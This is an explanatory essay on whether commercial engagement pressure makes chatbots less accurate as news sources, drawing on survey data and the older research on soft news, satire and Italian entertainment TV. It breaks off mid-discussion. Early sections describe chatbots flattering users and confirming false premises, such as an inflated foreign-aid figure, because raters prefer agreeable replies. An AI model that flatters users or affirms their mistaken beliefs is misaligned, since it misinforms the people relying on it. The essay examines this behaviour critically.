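# Engagement pressure and the accuracy of conversational AI as an information source

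## What engagement pressure is and how people use chatbots for information

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer typed questions in conversational prose, and many people now use them to find information. Engagement pressure is the commercial incentive for companies to design chatbots that people enjoy and return to, regardless of the effect on accuracy.

An American user might ask a chatbot how foreign aid affects the national debt and mention that aid takes up about a quarter of the federal budget. One reply could praise the question, accept that figure and explain how much the country could save by cutting aid. Another could start by pointing out that the true share is around 1%, so cutting aid would do little for the debt. Many users would find the first reply more pleasant. If they give it a thumbs-up or come back the next day, the company behind the chatbot has a reason to produce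 more replies like it.

Whether that reason leads to a misinformed public depends on a chain of steps. A company that relies on subscriptions or advertising needs people to keep using its product, so its staff track metrics such as daily users, return visits and the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. These metrics can guide training, for example when staff keep the version of a model that users preferred. Training changes the style of the answers, perhaps making them warmer or more flattering. The change in style may also affect the content of an answer, which may then change what the user believes.

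Any of these steps can fail. Someone who uses a chatbot to prepare a tax return wants the right number and may cancel their subscription after a bad mistake, which gives the company a financial reason to make the chatbot accurate. A friendly reply can still correct the user, and a user can read a false answer and disregard it. Even a good experiment on one step does not establish whether the others hold.

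### Three questions about accuracy

Three different questions are easy to confuse: whether the answer is true, whether the user ends up with truer beliefs, and whether the user would have learned anything without the chatbot.

An evaluator can judge whether an answer is true by checking it against the facts. In the foreign aid example, 1% is roughly right and a quarter is wrong. This doesn't show what the user came to believe, because the user may disbelieve the correct figure, skim past it, or push back until the chatbot gives way. To learn how the user's beliefs changed, a researcher has to measure them before and after the conversation. Even a clear improvement would not prove that the chatbot was a good source, because the user might have learned as much from a search engine or a newspaper. To test that possibility, the researcher needs a comparison group that used another source or none.

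The three can differ in practice. If one in ten of a chatbot's answers is wrong, a user who gives up a careful newspaper for it may end up worse informed, while a user who would otherwise have relied on a rumour on social media may end up better informed by the same answers.

### How companies train chatbots

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers) processes a vast amount of text from websites, books and computer code, repeatedly predicting what comes next. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. The network learns a great deal from the text, including its errors and prejudices. At this stage it only continues text, so if someone types in a question, it might produce an answer or five more questions, as on an exam sheet.

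Developers then collect conversations in which the assistant responds as they want, some written by people and some by other models, and fine-tune the model to predict those responses. These examples teach the model to answer at all, and they also set how long and polite its replies are and whether it points out mistaken premises.

Preference training comes next. Human raters, or sometimes another model, pick the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also use ratings from ordinary users in this process.

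Engagement pressure can enter most directly here, because raters may prefer a reply that is inaccurate. A rater who also believes that aid takes a quarter of the budget may well pick the reply that agrees. Much depends on who the raters are and what instructions they get, since a rater with time to look up the figure would reward the correction. Developers also train on signals that do not depend on what people like, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct, but few questions about public affairs can be checked automatically. A company can also change a finished model's behaviour without retraining it, by giving it written instructions before each conversation or connecting it to a search engine.

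### How many people get information from chatbots

Only a minority of people get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, bases its annual Digital News Report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The report's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. Among the youngest group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Use did not rise in the UK or the US, as Press Gazette noted in its coverage of the survey.

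American polling by the Pew Research Center does show a rise, on a looser measure. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Wording seems to matter a lot in these surveys. In the August poll, another 20% said they "rarely" got news this way, for a total of 35% who ever do. But when *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question in February, those who said they used chatbots to get news made up only 13% of all adults. Six months of growth can hardly explain the whole difference. People probably disagree about what counts as news, and someone who asks what a new tariff will do to prices may not think of it as news.

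Looking things up is far more common. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 42% use them to search for information, which is 86% of the users. The newest international figures come from a separate survey in nine countries, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, the report's co-author Simon (2026) writes that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. In the six countries with data going back to 2024, 24% had researched a topic, 20% had asked for advice, 18% had asked a factual question and 9% had used it to get news.

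Many people also see AI answers in search results without choosing to. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 59% of US adults see these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though some of them may just be noticing the summaries more. A search summary offers fewer opportunities for flattery than a conversation, so engagement pressure may work differently there.

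### Why people like them

People say they use AI more for ease than for accuracy. Simon reports that 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and 56% chose the ability to interact in ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. The Reuters Institute found that among people who use chatbots for news, 42% wanted more depth or explanation, 39% found chatbots faster than other ways of getting news, and 36% used them to summarise complicated stories. Asking a follow-up question was the most common use, at 42%, and a third asked chatbots to assess how reliable a news source was.

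Chatbot users are still more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots, at 44% against 17% in the Digital News Report. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, or good experiences may build trust, and a single survey cannot show which. Simon's figures are higher, but they cover only people who had used AI for the purpose in question. Of those who had used it for news, 72% trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who had asked it factual questions. However, according to Haner, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see inaccurate information there.

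Long interviews for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, help to explain how people can notice chatbots' errors and keep using them. In October 2025, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India for *Action, Ease & Personalization* (2026). All the participants used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens and talked through what they were doing.

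Many interviewees liked the chatbot's consistently upbeat tone, and several enjoyed compliments on their questions. They felt free to ask things they would have been embarrassed to ask a person; one interviewee in India called the chatbot a "brother" or "guru" because it never tired of irritating questions. The clean layout, with short bullet points and no advertisements, seemed to matter to them as much as the content. Well over half remembered receiving inaccurate information at some point. They tended to correct the chatbot gently and continue, but they were not as patient with news articles.

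Most of these users took links as a sign that an answer was accurate and seldom opened them. They checked an answer when the stakes were high or when it clashed with what they already thought. This matters for engagement pressure because users are least likely to catch an error when the question is low-stakes and the answer agrees with their mistaken belief.

One conversation that CNTI published shows how a user can come to prefer the less cautious product. An interviewee in India asked several chatbots how long Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, would stay in power. The interviewee then asked for a shorter answer, and finally for a yes or no. ChatGPT said yes, Powell was very likely to stay until May 2026. Google's AI Mode said it couldn't give a yes or no because the outcome depended on future events. The interviewee took this refusal as a sign that Google was entangled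 in politics, and described ChatGPT as more of a "casual partner".

The interviews could not show how many users companies lose because of errors, since the researchers recruited weekly users and so missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad answer. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 45% of non-users named distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them. Among users, 36% enjoyed chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, while 25% enjoyed them not too much or not at all.

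### What people would use instead

People who use chatbots for news click through to sources more often than one widely repeated figure makes it seem. The Reuters Institute found that across 27 markets, 4% of respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Among those users, the share is therefore about 44%, though it could be anywhere between roughly 37% and 53% because both figures are rounded. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% right beside the level of trust among active users, which makes it look as if only one user in 25 clicks through.

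This is self-reported, and people may overstate it. The interviewees CNTI observed rarely opened links. Among people who do click, chatbot users are less likely than search users to want more detail (51% versus 59%) and more likely to want to verify the news or learn about its source.

Without chatbots, most people who use them for news would probably turn to another source. Use is highest among the heaviest news consumers, at 18%, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. None of the CNTI interviewees relied on chatbots alone to learn what was happening. Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, cites an estimate from the web analytics company Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. Still, AI is replacing some use of other sources, since people who use it for information told Simon and colleagues that they now use search engines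 and news sites less.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 58% of chatbot users think chatbots make them better informed, while 10% think chatbots make them less informed. A user whose chatbot wrongly confirms that foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget would presumably also feel better informed.

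## Whether soft news informs people who avoid the news

Broadcasters faced a version of engagement pressure decades before chatbots. In the 1980s and 1990s, cable television gave American viewers far more to choose from. News producers made their programmes more entertaining to hold an audience, and talk shows and celebrity programmes began to cover some politics. Political scientists disagreed about whether viewers learned anything from these programmes.

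### What soft news is

Patterson (2000), in *Doing Well and Doing Good*, describes soft news as more sensational, more practical, less time-sensitive, and more focused on personalities and single incidents than other news. Reports on a house fire or a film star's divorce would qualify, but a report on a budget vote would not. Other scholars use the term for everything that is not hard news, or for a more personal way of writing about any subject.

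American news grew softer by all of these standards. Patterson randomly sampled 5,331 stories from 1980 to 1999 from two television networks, two news magazines, three leading newspapers and 26 local dailies. The share of stories with no clear connection to public policy rose from under 35% to about half. The share with moderate or high sensationalism rose from about 25% to nearly 40%, and the share with a human-interest element from under 11% to 26%. Reporters also used "I" and "me" more often, and used words for groups and institutions less often.

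Patterson argues that this change left the public less informed. Patterson concedes that soft news brings in some people who would otherwise ignore the news and know even less, but concludes that it "imposes a net cost on democracy". The main example is crime. During part of the 1990s, crime coverage soared, and people came to believe that crime was rising when it was falling. Patterson also suspects that soft news drives away the most loyal part of the audience. In a national survey, 63% of respondents preferred news about major events and issues, while 24% preferred news about specific incidents such as a crime or a fire. People who preferred major events and issues used the news more, but they were more likely to call it superficial and to say they were paying less attention than before.

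Patterson's content analysis is good evidence that the news changed. It is weaker evidence about what the public knew, because Patterson did not test anyone's knowledge, and news audiences were shrinking anyway as people moved to cable and the internet. It also covers only newspapers, news magazines and conventional newscasts, whose audiences had already chosen to follow the news. Those people probably learn less about the budget when an editor replaces a budget story with a murder story. But the case for soft news depends on people who would otherwise have watched a sitcom, and they have much less to lose.

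### How entertainment can pay for attention

*Sex, Lies, and War* (Baum, 2002) made that case, and Baum expanded it into a book, *Soft News Goes to War* (2003). The theory starts from the fact that half an hour spent on a newscast can't be spent on something more enjoyable. People who care about politics get enough out of the newscast to make up for this, while those who don't care get very little and watch something else. Baum assumes only that people know what they like and choose accordingly, not that they calculate this carefully.

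Baum argues that the benefit most people expect from political information has hardly changed in half a century, but that getting it now takes less time and effort. Someone who has already chosen to watch a celebrity programme can follow its coverage of a war with almost no extra effort, and picks up some information about foreign policy as a by-product of being entertained.

Producers of soft news programmes choose political stories that offer violence, heroism, scandal or an obvious villain, so they cover foreign military crises but ignore most other foreign news and most domestic policy. The theory therefore predicts that uninterested people will pay more attention to a few dramatic issues without becoming more interested in politics. It also depends on producers raising these issues unasked, whereas a chatbot mostly deals with whatever the user brings up.

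The audiences for network news and soft news can react very differently to the same event. In the book's opening chapter, *War and Entertainment*, Baum reports that in the first week of the scandal over President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern, ratings for the networks' evening newscasts rose by only about 6%, while some soft news programmes gained 60% or more.

To test the theory, Baum compared people's media habits with how closely they said they followed several foreign crises and other issues, some with the drama that soft news producers look for and some without it. Including the undramatic issues helped check whether soft news viewers were simply more inclined to tell a pollster that they follow things, since they would then claim to follow those issues too. Baum found that soft news had drawn politically uninvolved Americans to foreign crises and similar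 issues, which narrowed the gap in attention between them and everyone else. Later analyses in the book also suggest that soft news mattered mainly for people who might otherwise have avoided foreign policy altogether.

Baum counts people as attentive to an issue if they know it exists and have taken in some further information about it, even if they don't understand it or find it important. He allows that someone could watch many hours of coverage and retain mostly false or irrelevant information.

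### The missile strikes of August 1998

Baum opens the book with a case in which soft news reached a large audience and may have misled part of it. On 20 August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at six suspected terrorist sites in Afghanistan and Sudan. The Clinton administration called the strikes retaliation for attacks on two American embassies in East Africa, for which it blamed Osama bin Laden. Three days earlier, Clinton had testified to a grand jury about Lewinsky.

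By that evening almost three-quarters of the public had heard about the strikes. In a survey the next day, 79% said they had followed the story very or fairly closely. Entertainment Tonight, Access Hollywood and Extra all led with it, and it dominated the late-night talk shows. A typical edition of Entertainment Tonight drew about 6 million households, compared with 6 to 8 million for each network's evening newscast. A person who never watched a newscast could easily have come across the story.

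Soft news coverage of the strikes was largely about their resemblance to the film *Wag the Dog*. In the film, a president accused of molesting a young girl hires a political operative, who gets a Hollywood producer to fake a war in Albania and distract the public until the election. Baum reviewed a week of transcripts from twelve soft news programmes and found that 35 of their 46 stories about the strikes (76%) made the comparison. On the three networks' evening newscasts, only 11 of 69 stories (16%) mentioned either the film or Lewinsky. The networks concentrated on the tactics of the attack and what it meant for the fight against terrorism.

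Many people shared the suspicion that soft news repeatedly raised. In one poll, 60% of respondents who had not finished high school thought Clinton's political troubles had influenced the decision "a great deal", compared with 31% of those with a college degree. Baum connects this to the coverage, since less educated people are the main audience for soft news. The connection is plausible but indirect, because the poll figures are broken down by education, not by what people watched. Baum grants that many people needed no help to notice the parallel, and less educated people might have been just as suspicious without watching soft news.

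It is also hard to say how wrong the suspicious viewers were, because nobody can look up a president's motives the way they can look up the foreign aid budget. Most Americans did not believe that the strikes were merely a ploy, but in some polls as many as 40% thought distraction was at least one of the reasons. The clearer problem is that soft news could distort the picture through its emphasis, even if every statement in it was true. A viewer who saw only soft news would have learned that the strikes took place, heard a great deal about an unproven theory, and probably heard little about the terrorists who were the target.

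### What fans of soft news knew

In *Any Good News in Soft News?*, Prior (2003) turned from whether soft news increases people's attention to whether it increases their knowledge. In February and March 2002, the survey company Knowledge Networks put Prior's questions to 2,358 randomly selected Americans online. The company recruited its panel by dialling random telephone numbers and gave members free internet access, so the sample was not limited to people who already had it.

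Respondents ranked their favourites among eight kinds of news. Two were infotainment: talk shows such as Letterman or Oprah, and celebrity news shows such as Entertainment Tonight. Only 5% ranked either of these first, while 38% chose local television news, 27% national television news and 15% newspapers. About 30% had an infotainment format among their top three, and roughly a third actively disliked at least one of the two.

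Baum had described a much bigger audience for soft news, and part of the disagreement is over how to count it. Entertainment Tonight and Oprah each drew about as many households as a network newscast. Prior pointed out that the newscasts mostly aired at the same time, so their audiences could be added together, while the soft programmes aired at different hours and may have reached many of the same households. By that reasoning, hard news could have had at least three viewers for every viewer of soft news. In *Soft News and Political Knowledge*, Baum (2003) replied that the soft news audience was large and perhaps rivalled the audience for hard news. The two also define soft news differently. Baum includes network magazine programmes, while Prior leaves them out of his two categories, although the best known of them, 60 Minutes, had very high ratings.

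Prior also checked the premise that people watch soft news to be entertained. The survey measured how much respondents liked news, using statements such as "I hate to miss the news", and how much they liked television as entertainment. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). People who love entertainment are therefore about as likely as anyone else to enjoy the news.

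People's taste for entertainment and their taste for news both helped predict who liked soft news. With other traits held at their averages, the probability of ranking a soft format in the top three rose from about 0.1 for people who cared least for entertainment to over 0.5 for those who cared most. It fell from about 0.5 to 0.2 as liking for news increased. This supports Baum's account of who watches soft news and why.

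Prior then asked 11 factual questions. Four were about scandals, such as which politician had confessed to having a child outside marriage (Jesse Jackson). Three were about the "War on Terrorism", including which of four listed countries borders Afghanistan (Pakistan). The other four were standard hard news questions, such as which party controlled the House of Representatives. For each question, Prior estimated how the chance of a correct answer changed with a person's ranking of each format. The estimates controlled for the person's rankings of the other formats and for education, income, age, political interest and several other traits.

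The table counts the questions on which people who ranked a format higher were significantly more likely to be right. "Significantly" means that if the ranking made no difference, a result this strong would come up less than one time in 20.

| Preferred format | Scandals (4 questions) | War on Terrorism (3) | Hard news (4) | Total (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National TV news | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Newspapers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
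| News magazines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Talk shows | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Internet news | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Radio news | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Celebrity news shows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local TV news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two soft formats had a significant positive effect in 5 of 22 tests. Prior found only very limited evidence that people learn from soft news. Even on scandals, where soft news should help most, fans of national television news did much better. The one success for celebrity news shows was that their fans were more likely to know that a flight attendant had claimed to have had an affair with Congressman Gary Condit.

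Talk shows look better than Prior's summary suggests. They had significant positive results in four of 11 tests, the same count as for radio and internet news. Chance alone would produce one such result in about 40 tests, so four in 11 is hard to dismiss. Fans of talk shows were more likely to know that President Bush's daughter Jenna had been arrested for underage drinking, that Pakistan borders Afghanistan, that crime had fallen over the past ten years, and that Republicans are more conservative than Democrats. The crime result counts against Patterson's main example of harm from soft news, the mistaken belief that crime was rising. Prior cautions that some respondents may have understood "talk shows" to include serious political interviews, such as those on Sunday mornings.

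The gains were still modest. Prior used respondents' answers to score each format from 0 (disliked) to 5 (first choice). Each one-point increase for talk shows raised the odds of knowing which party is more conservative by about 22%, the strongest result for either soft format. A one-point increase for national television news raised the odds of knowing about Jackson's child by about 38%. The estimates for soft formats were roughly as precise as those for national news, so noisier measurement alone does not explain the weaker results.

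Prior calls local television news "the real villain of our story". People who ranked it higher did worse on all four hard news questions, though the difference was significant on only two: which party is more conservative, and how much the government spends on foreign aid. Even a small effect could matter because local news was so popular. However, local news fans did not do significantly worse on questions about the scandals or the war.

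The foreign aid question was one of the hardest. Only 20% of respondents answered it correctly, even though Prior accepted any answer of 5% of the budget or less. A preference for news magazines or internet news predicted a correct answer, but a preference for newspapers or national television news did not. People who follow the news regularly may still have the wrong figure if the coverage seldom includes the right one.

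### Whether recall is the right test

Baum replied that defining learning as recalling facts long afterwards is very restrictive. Some psychologists believe that people keep a running impression of a politician, adjust it whenever they hear something relevant, and then forget what they heard. A voter might learn from a talk show that a candidate opposes a popular health programme and think a little less of the candidate. If the voter couldn't name the programme a month later, a researcher using a factual quiz would conclude that the voter had learned nothing.

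Prior had raised the same possibility and thought it would be premature to call soft news bad for democracy. Baum called Prior's results a valuable contribution. They still disagree, mostly about emphasis. Baum presents evidence that soft news changes the attitudes of inattentive people and adds to their factual knowledge in some fairly predictable contexts, while Prior stresses that such gains were rare across a range of questions.

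To show that soft news leaves people better informed, and doesn't just change their attitudes, a researcher needs a standard for good judgement. In *The Oprah Effect*, Baum and Jamison (2006) used whether people vote for the candidate who best represents their stated preferences, a standard that does not depend on the researchers' own politics. Using the 2000 National Election Study, a large American survey, they compared politically inattentive people who watched daytime talk shows with those who did not. The viewers were more likely to vote in line with their own preferences. Baum and Jamison argue that soft news is more efficient than hard news for inattentive people, because they often find hard news unappealing.

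Soft news may have been much more useful to voters in 2000 than in earlier elections, because it had mostly ignored electoral politics until then. Baum notes that appearing on entertainment programmes became a mainstream strategy for presidential candidates that year. Viewers who never watched a debate could see the candidates in conversation and get some sense of where they stood.

People can also vote consistently with preferences that rest on false beliefs. Someone who thinks foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget may want deep cuts and correctly pick the candidate who promises them. By Baum and Jamison's standard, that vote is competent, although the person might want something different after learning the true figure.

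Other work by Baum links soft news to what inattentive people want from foreign policy. Baum (2004), in *Circling the Wagons*, argues that the style of soft coverage encourages distrust of an active foreign policy. Among the least politically attentive Americans, exposure to soft news was associated with more isolationist views in general and with opposition to an active US policy in Bosnia. This pattern did not appear for traditional news or among more attentive people. Baum (2007), in *Soft News and Foreign Policy*, adds that consumers of soft news care less about geopolitics than about "body bags", which gives politicians a reason to talk about casualties.

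Isolationist views are not mistakes. A person who hears mainly about dead soldiers might reach a reasonable conclusion about the harm a war does, or might overlook a good reason for fighting it. These results are evidence that what people take from soft news can matter politically even when they remember few facts. Whether soft news improves their judgment depends on what the coverage left out.

### Why the surveys cannot settle cause

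Most of this evidence comes from surveys that compare different people at one point in time. Such a survey might find that, among people who care little for politics, those who watch talk shows follow a war more closely. The same result would appear if the shows got them interested in the war, if sociable people both enjoy talk shows and hear more about the war from friends, or if people who were already curious about the war tuned in because the hosts were discussing it.

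Researchers can reduce the problem by holding other traits constant, as Prior did with education and political interest. But they can control only for traits they have measured, and a few survey questions measure interest imperfectly. Prior argued that existing knowledge was unlikely to explain the results for internet news, because most of the questions concerned recent events and the results barely changed after adjusting for knowledge of how government works. This makes it less likely that internet news merely attracted people who already knew more, but it doesn't rule this out, because a person can follow current events closely without knowing how the courts work.

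Baum also looked for changes over time, for example by comparing public attention to the Korean, Vietnam and Persian Gulf wars. If soft news draws in uninterested people, more of them should have followed recent crises than those that occurred before such programmes spread. But wars differ in many other ways, and Baum acknowledges that none of these comparisons is a "smoking gun".

Measuring what people watch is also difficult. Baum combined people's reports of their viewing with how much attention they said they paid to soft news topics. As Prior points out, people misreport their viewing badly, and someone who claims to follow soft news closely may also claim to follow wars closely. Prior used people's preferences instead, which avoids asking them to remember what they watched. But people don't always watch the shows they like, and someone who loves Oprah may always be at work when it airs.

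These weaknesses affect the unfavourable findings as well. Fans of local news may know less about politics because of what local stations broadcast, or people who know little about politics may prefer local news. Selection can also hide real learning. If talk shows attract people who know less to begin with, in ways the survey can't account for, and then teach them something, those viewers might end up with average scores and the survey would show no effect.

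The evidence is therefore stronger for attention than for knowledge. Soft news viewers followed dramatic issues in particular, as Baum's theory predicts, and a general habit of exaggerating would not easily explain this. Prior's results make it unlikely that celebrity news shows turned their fans into well-informed citizens, but they do not rule out small gains among people who would otherwise have learned nothing. Prior expected any link between soft news and knowledge to be stronger among people who watched at least some news. If anything, it was stronger among those who said they watched none, which points towards such gains, though most of these differences were not statistically significant.

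Baum and Jamison's result on judgement is encouraging, but it too leaves the cause uncertain, because inattentive people who choose talk shows may differ from those who choose something else. To separate a programme's effect from who chooses to watch it, researchers have to assign people to programmes at random, as in experiments on satire, or compare places that received a channel at different times, as economists did with the Italian broadcaster Mediaset.

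## What entertainment adds or costs when the facts are the same

Even when researchers assign people to programmes at random, the result depends on what the comparison group sees. Suppose a researcher shows some people a comedy sketch that mentions the true share of the US budget spent on foreign aid. If the others watch a clip about hurricanes, the comedy viewers will probably do better on a question about aid, because only they heard the answer. If the others read a plain news report with the same figure, any difference must come from the comedy.

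The hurricane clip is a useful comparison for people who would otherwise have heard nothing about aid, like the inattentive viewers in Baum's theory, and the news report is useful for people who would have read the news anyway. *More engagement equals more persuasion* (Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom, 2025) explains that researchers choose between these comparisons partly according to whom they think satire attracts. Some believe it draws people who follow little news, because it makes current affairs easier and more fun, while others believe it draws people who already follow the news, because the jokes are hard to understand without some background.

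### Satirical news against plain news

The meta-analysis *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) combined the results of 70 studies with 22,969 participants. People learned more from satirical news than from a message with no relevant information, but not more than from regular news with similar content. Satire gave them more pleasure than regular news, but they were also more likely to discount it, treating it as not meant seriously and giving it less weight.

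Satire, then, seems to inform people who would otherwise get no news. People who would otherwise read a news report find satire more pleasant but learn no more from it. They don't seem to learn much less either, although a small difference could have gone undetected.

Burgers and Brugman found only limited evidence that satire changes opinions. The effect was stronger among students than in the general population, among Republicans than among other voters, and for television than for print or online satire. It was also stronger when the satire attacked people or organisations.

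An older meta-analysis looks more favourable to humour. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies from several fields and found a correlation of .23 between humour and knowledge. If the groups with and without humour were the same size and their scores followed a bell curve, the average person who got the humorous message scored higher than about 68% of those who didn't (50% would mean no effect). The correlation was weaker for attitudes (.12, or about 60%) and for what people intended to do (.09).

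The two meta-analyses may not conflict. Satirical news is one of many uses of humour, and a joke might help more in a dull lesson than in a news report that is already interesting. Some of the 89 studies may also have compared a funny message with one that contained less information, in which case part of the .23 would come from the extra information.

Walter and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humour up to a point, then fell. The subject of the joke also seems to matter. *How Humorous Posts Influence Engagement With Political Posts on Social Media* cites work by Matthes (2013) on political speeches, where jokes unrelated to politics could distract people from learning, while political jokes could make them think more about the politics.

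Miczo and Zhao (2026) reviewed 34 experiments in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*. More than half measured attitudes and more than half measured emotional responses, but few measured what people knew afterwards. Much of the evidence on humour is therefore only indirectly relevant to whether people end up better informed.

### How people discount a joke

A joke gives the audience a reason to doubt that the speaker means what they say. A viewer who hears a comedian call a senator a crook may laugh, decide it was only a joke, and keep the same opinion of the senator.

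Researchers disagree about how discounting a message as a joke affects persuasion. In one account, which Brugman and colleagues trace to Nabi and colleagues (2007), people treat the joke as irrelevant to their own judgement and argue against it in their heads, so it persuades them less. Other researchers think people don't bother to examine something they regard as just a joke, and its criticism can influence them without their noticing.

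People may also discount only part of a message. Miczo and Zhao's example is a 2016 joke by late-night host Conan O'Brien that Donald Trump had fallen to second place in a national poll but still led among Germans of the 1930s. A viewer could dismiss the comparison with Nazi supporters and still remember the poll. This may explain how people learn about as much from satire as from regular news even though they discount it more.

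Some researchers expected people to discount a joke's claims less over time, because they might remember a claim after forgetting it came from a joke. Walter and colleagues found no support for this. If they are right, there is less reason to worry that jokes become false beliefs weeks later.

People can also discount a humorous message when humour has no overall effect on their attitudes. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (Droog and Burgers, 2024) reports six experiments with 3,139 participants. Humorous messages gained agreement because people found them funny and felt less angry, but lost agreement because people discounted them more and felt less worried. These influences offset each other, suppressing any overall effect on attitudes. The balance probably varies from person to person. The University of Miami's *Understanding the many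 uses of humor* (2026) describes research by Nick Carcioppolo that identified groups more or less open to persuasion through humour.

### Whether enjoyment makes a message more persuasive

Brugman and colleagues tested the idea that people accept a satirical message because they enjoy it. They took a satirical article from The Onion that mocked McDonald's for advertising healthier food and suggested that the company mainly wanted more profit. They also wrote two plain articles, one about the same campaign without the criticism and one about Adidas making its clothing more sustainable.

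In the American experiment, 679 people each read one article after being told that it came from either a current affairs website or one that satirizes current affairs. They rated how much they trusted McDonald's and whether it was truly committed to helping people make healthy choices, then how much they had enjoyed the article and how meaningful they had found it.

Readers of the satire distrusted McDonald's more than readers of the plain article about the same campaign did, but no more than people who had read about Adidas. A researcher with only one of these comparison groups could have concluded that satire persuades people or that it doesn't, depending on the group. Brugman and colleagues suspect that the plain article raised trust in McDonald's because it described the campaign without criticism.

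Enjoyment worked against the satire's message. The American readers enjoyed the satire more than the plain articles, but the more people enjoyed their article, the less they distrusted McDonald's. An experiment with 675 people in the Netherlands gave nearly the same results, except that the Dutch readers enjoyed the satire no more than the plain articles. In both countries, people who found their article more meaningful also distrusted McDonald's less.

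This fits the view that people who are having fun take the criticism less seriously. But participants weren't assigned to enjoy what they read, and someone who already liked McDonald's might have enjoyed reading about it more. The satire also differed from the plain articles in both humor and criticism, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. It used only one satirical story, about one company.

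The British Psychological Society describes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of humour. Its 1,311 participants watched either a satirical clip, such as one from Saturday Night Live, or a directly critical video. They considered the two kinds of video equally critical, but those who saw the satire rated the target's reputation slightly lower, which suggests they didn't simply dismiss it as a joke. Satire may therefore work better against a person's reputation than against a company's claims, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

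### Correcting a false story with jokes

These experiments don't show whether satire makes people's beliefs more accurate, because a lower opinion of a company or a celebrity may be fair or unfair. *Fighting lies with facts or humor* (Boukes and Hameleers, 2022) came closer by using claims that official statistics could settle. In October 2020, the researchers ran an online experiment with 849 Americans, most of whom read a false news story that crime was rising in the Miami area. One version also blamed undocumented Latino immigrants.

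Some of these participants then read a correction modelled on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. It gave the real crime figures and rated the story "pants on fire", the site's label for the worst falsehoods. Others read a satirical version with the same figures and rating, plus two funny quotes from a fictional politician. This version carried the name of The Onion. The rest read an unrelated item about hurricanes. The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 7, where lower numbers mean less belief in the false story.

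| What people read after the false story | Agreement with its claims | How accurate they thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated item about hurricanes | 3.57 | 3.29 |
| Regular fact-check | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| Satirical fact-check | 2.95 | 2.35 |

Both corrections clearly worked, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. The regular fact-check worked particularly well on people who already doubted that crime was rising and that immigrants were to blame. The satirical one worked whatever people already believed, which gives some support to the idea that humour can overcome people's resistance to correction.

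However, the satire may have widened the gap between people's feelings towards supporters of their own party and supporters of the other party. On a scale from −9 to 9, this gap was 0.92 points larger among people who read the satire than among people who read about hurricanes, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The satirical and regular fact-checks did not differ significantly on this measure.

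Among the studies described here, this one comes closest to changing only the humour, but the humour was mild. On a scale of 1 to 7 for how satirical the correction was, participants gave the satirical version an average of only 4.29 and the regular one 3.49. A much funnier text might have taught people less, or its humour might have led them to read more carefully. In addition, some of the statements used to measure agreement were opinions, such as that governors should worry more about crime.

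### Years of light entertainment in Italy

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) used the arrival of commercial television in Italy to study what years of entertainment do to people, which an experiment with one article can't show. Silvio Berlusconi, a businessman who later became prime minister, launched a private channel in 1980 and had bought two competitors by 1984. The three channels became Mediaset, whose signal reached about half of the population in 1985 and nearly everyone by the end of 1990.

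Early Mediaset broadcast almost nothing but entertainment. Between 1983 and 1987, light entertainment took up 63% of its airtime and films another 27%, while the state broadcaster, RAI, devoted 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to educational programmes. Mediaset had no newscasts until 1991, so for most of the 1980s its channels carried very little news that could have been inaccurate.

Mediaset reached richer and larger towns first, so comparing towns that got it early with towns that got it late would be misleading. Durante and colleagues therefore used differences in reception caused by hills, which block television signals. They calculated how strong the signal was in each town in 1985 and how strong it would have been over open ground. If two neighbouring towns would have had the same signal over open ground, any difference in their actual reception comes from the terrain between them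 and the transmitter, which has little to do with politics.

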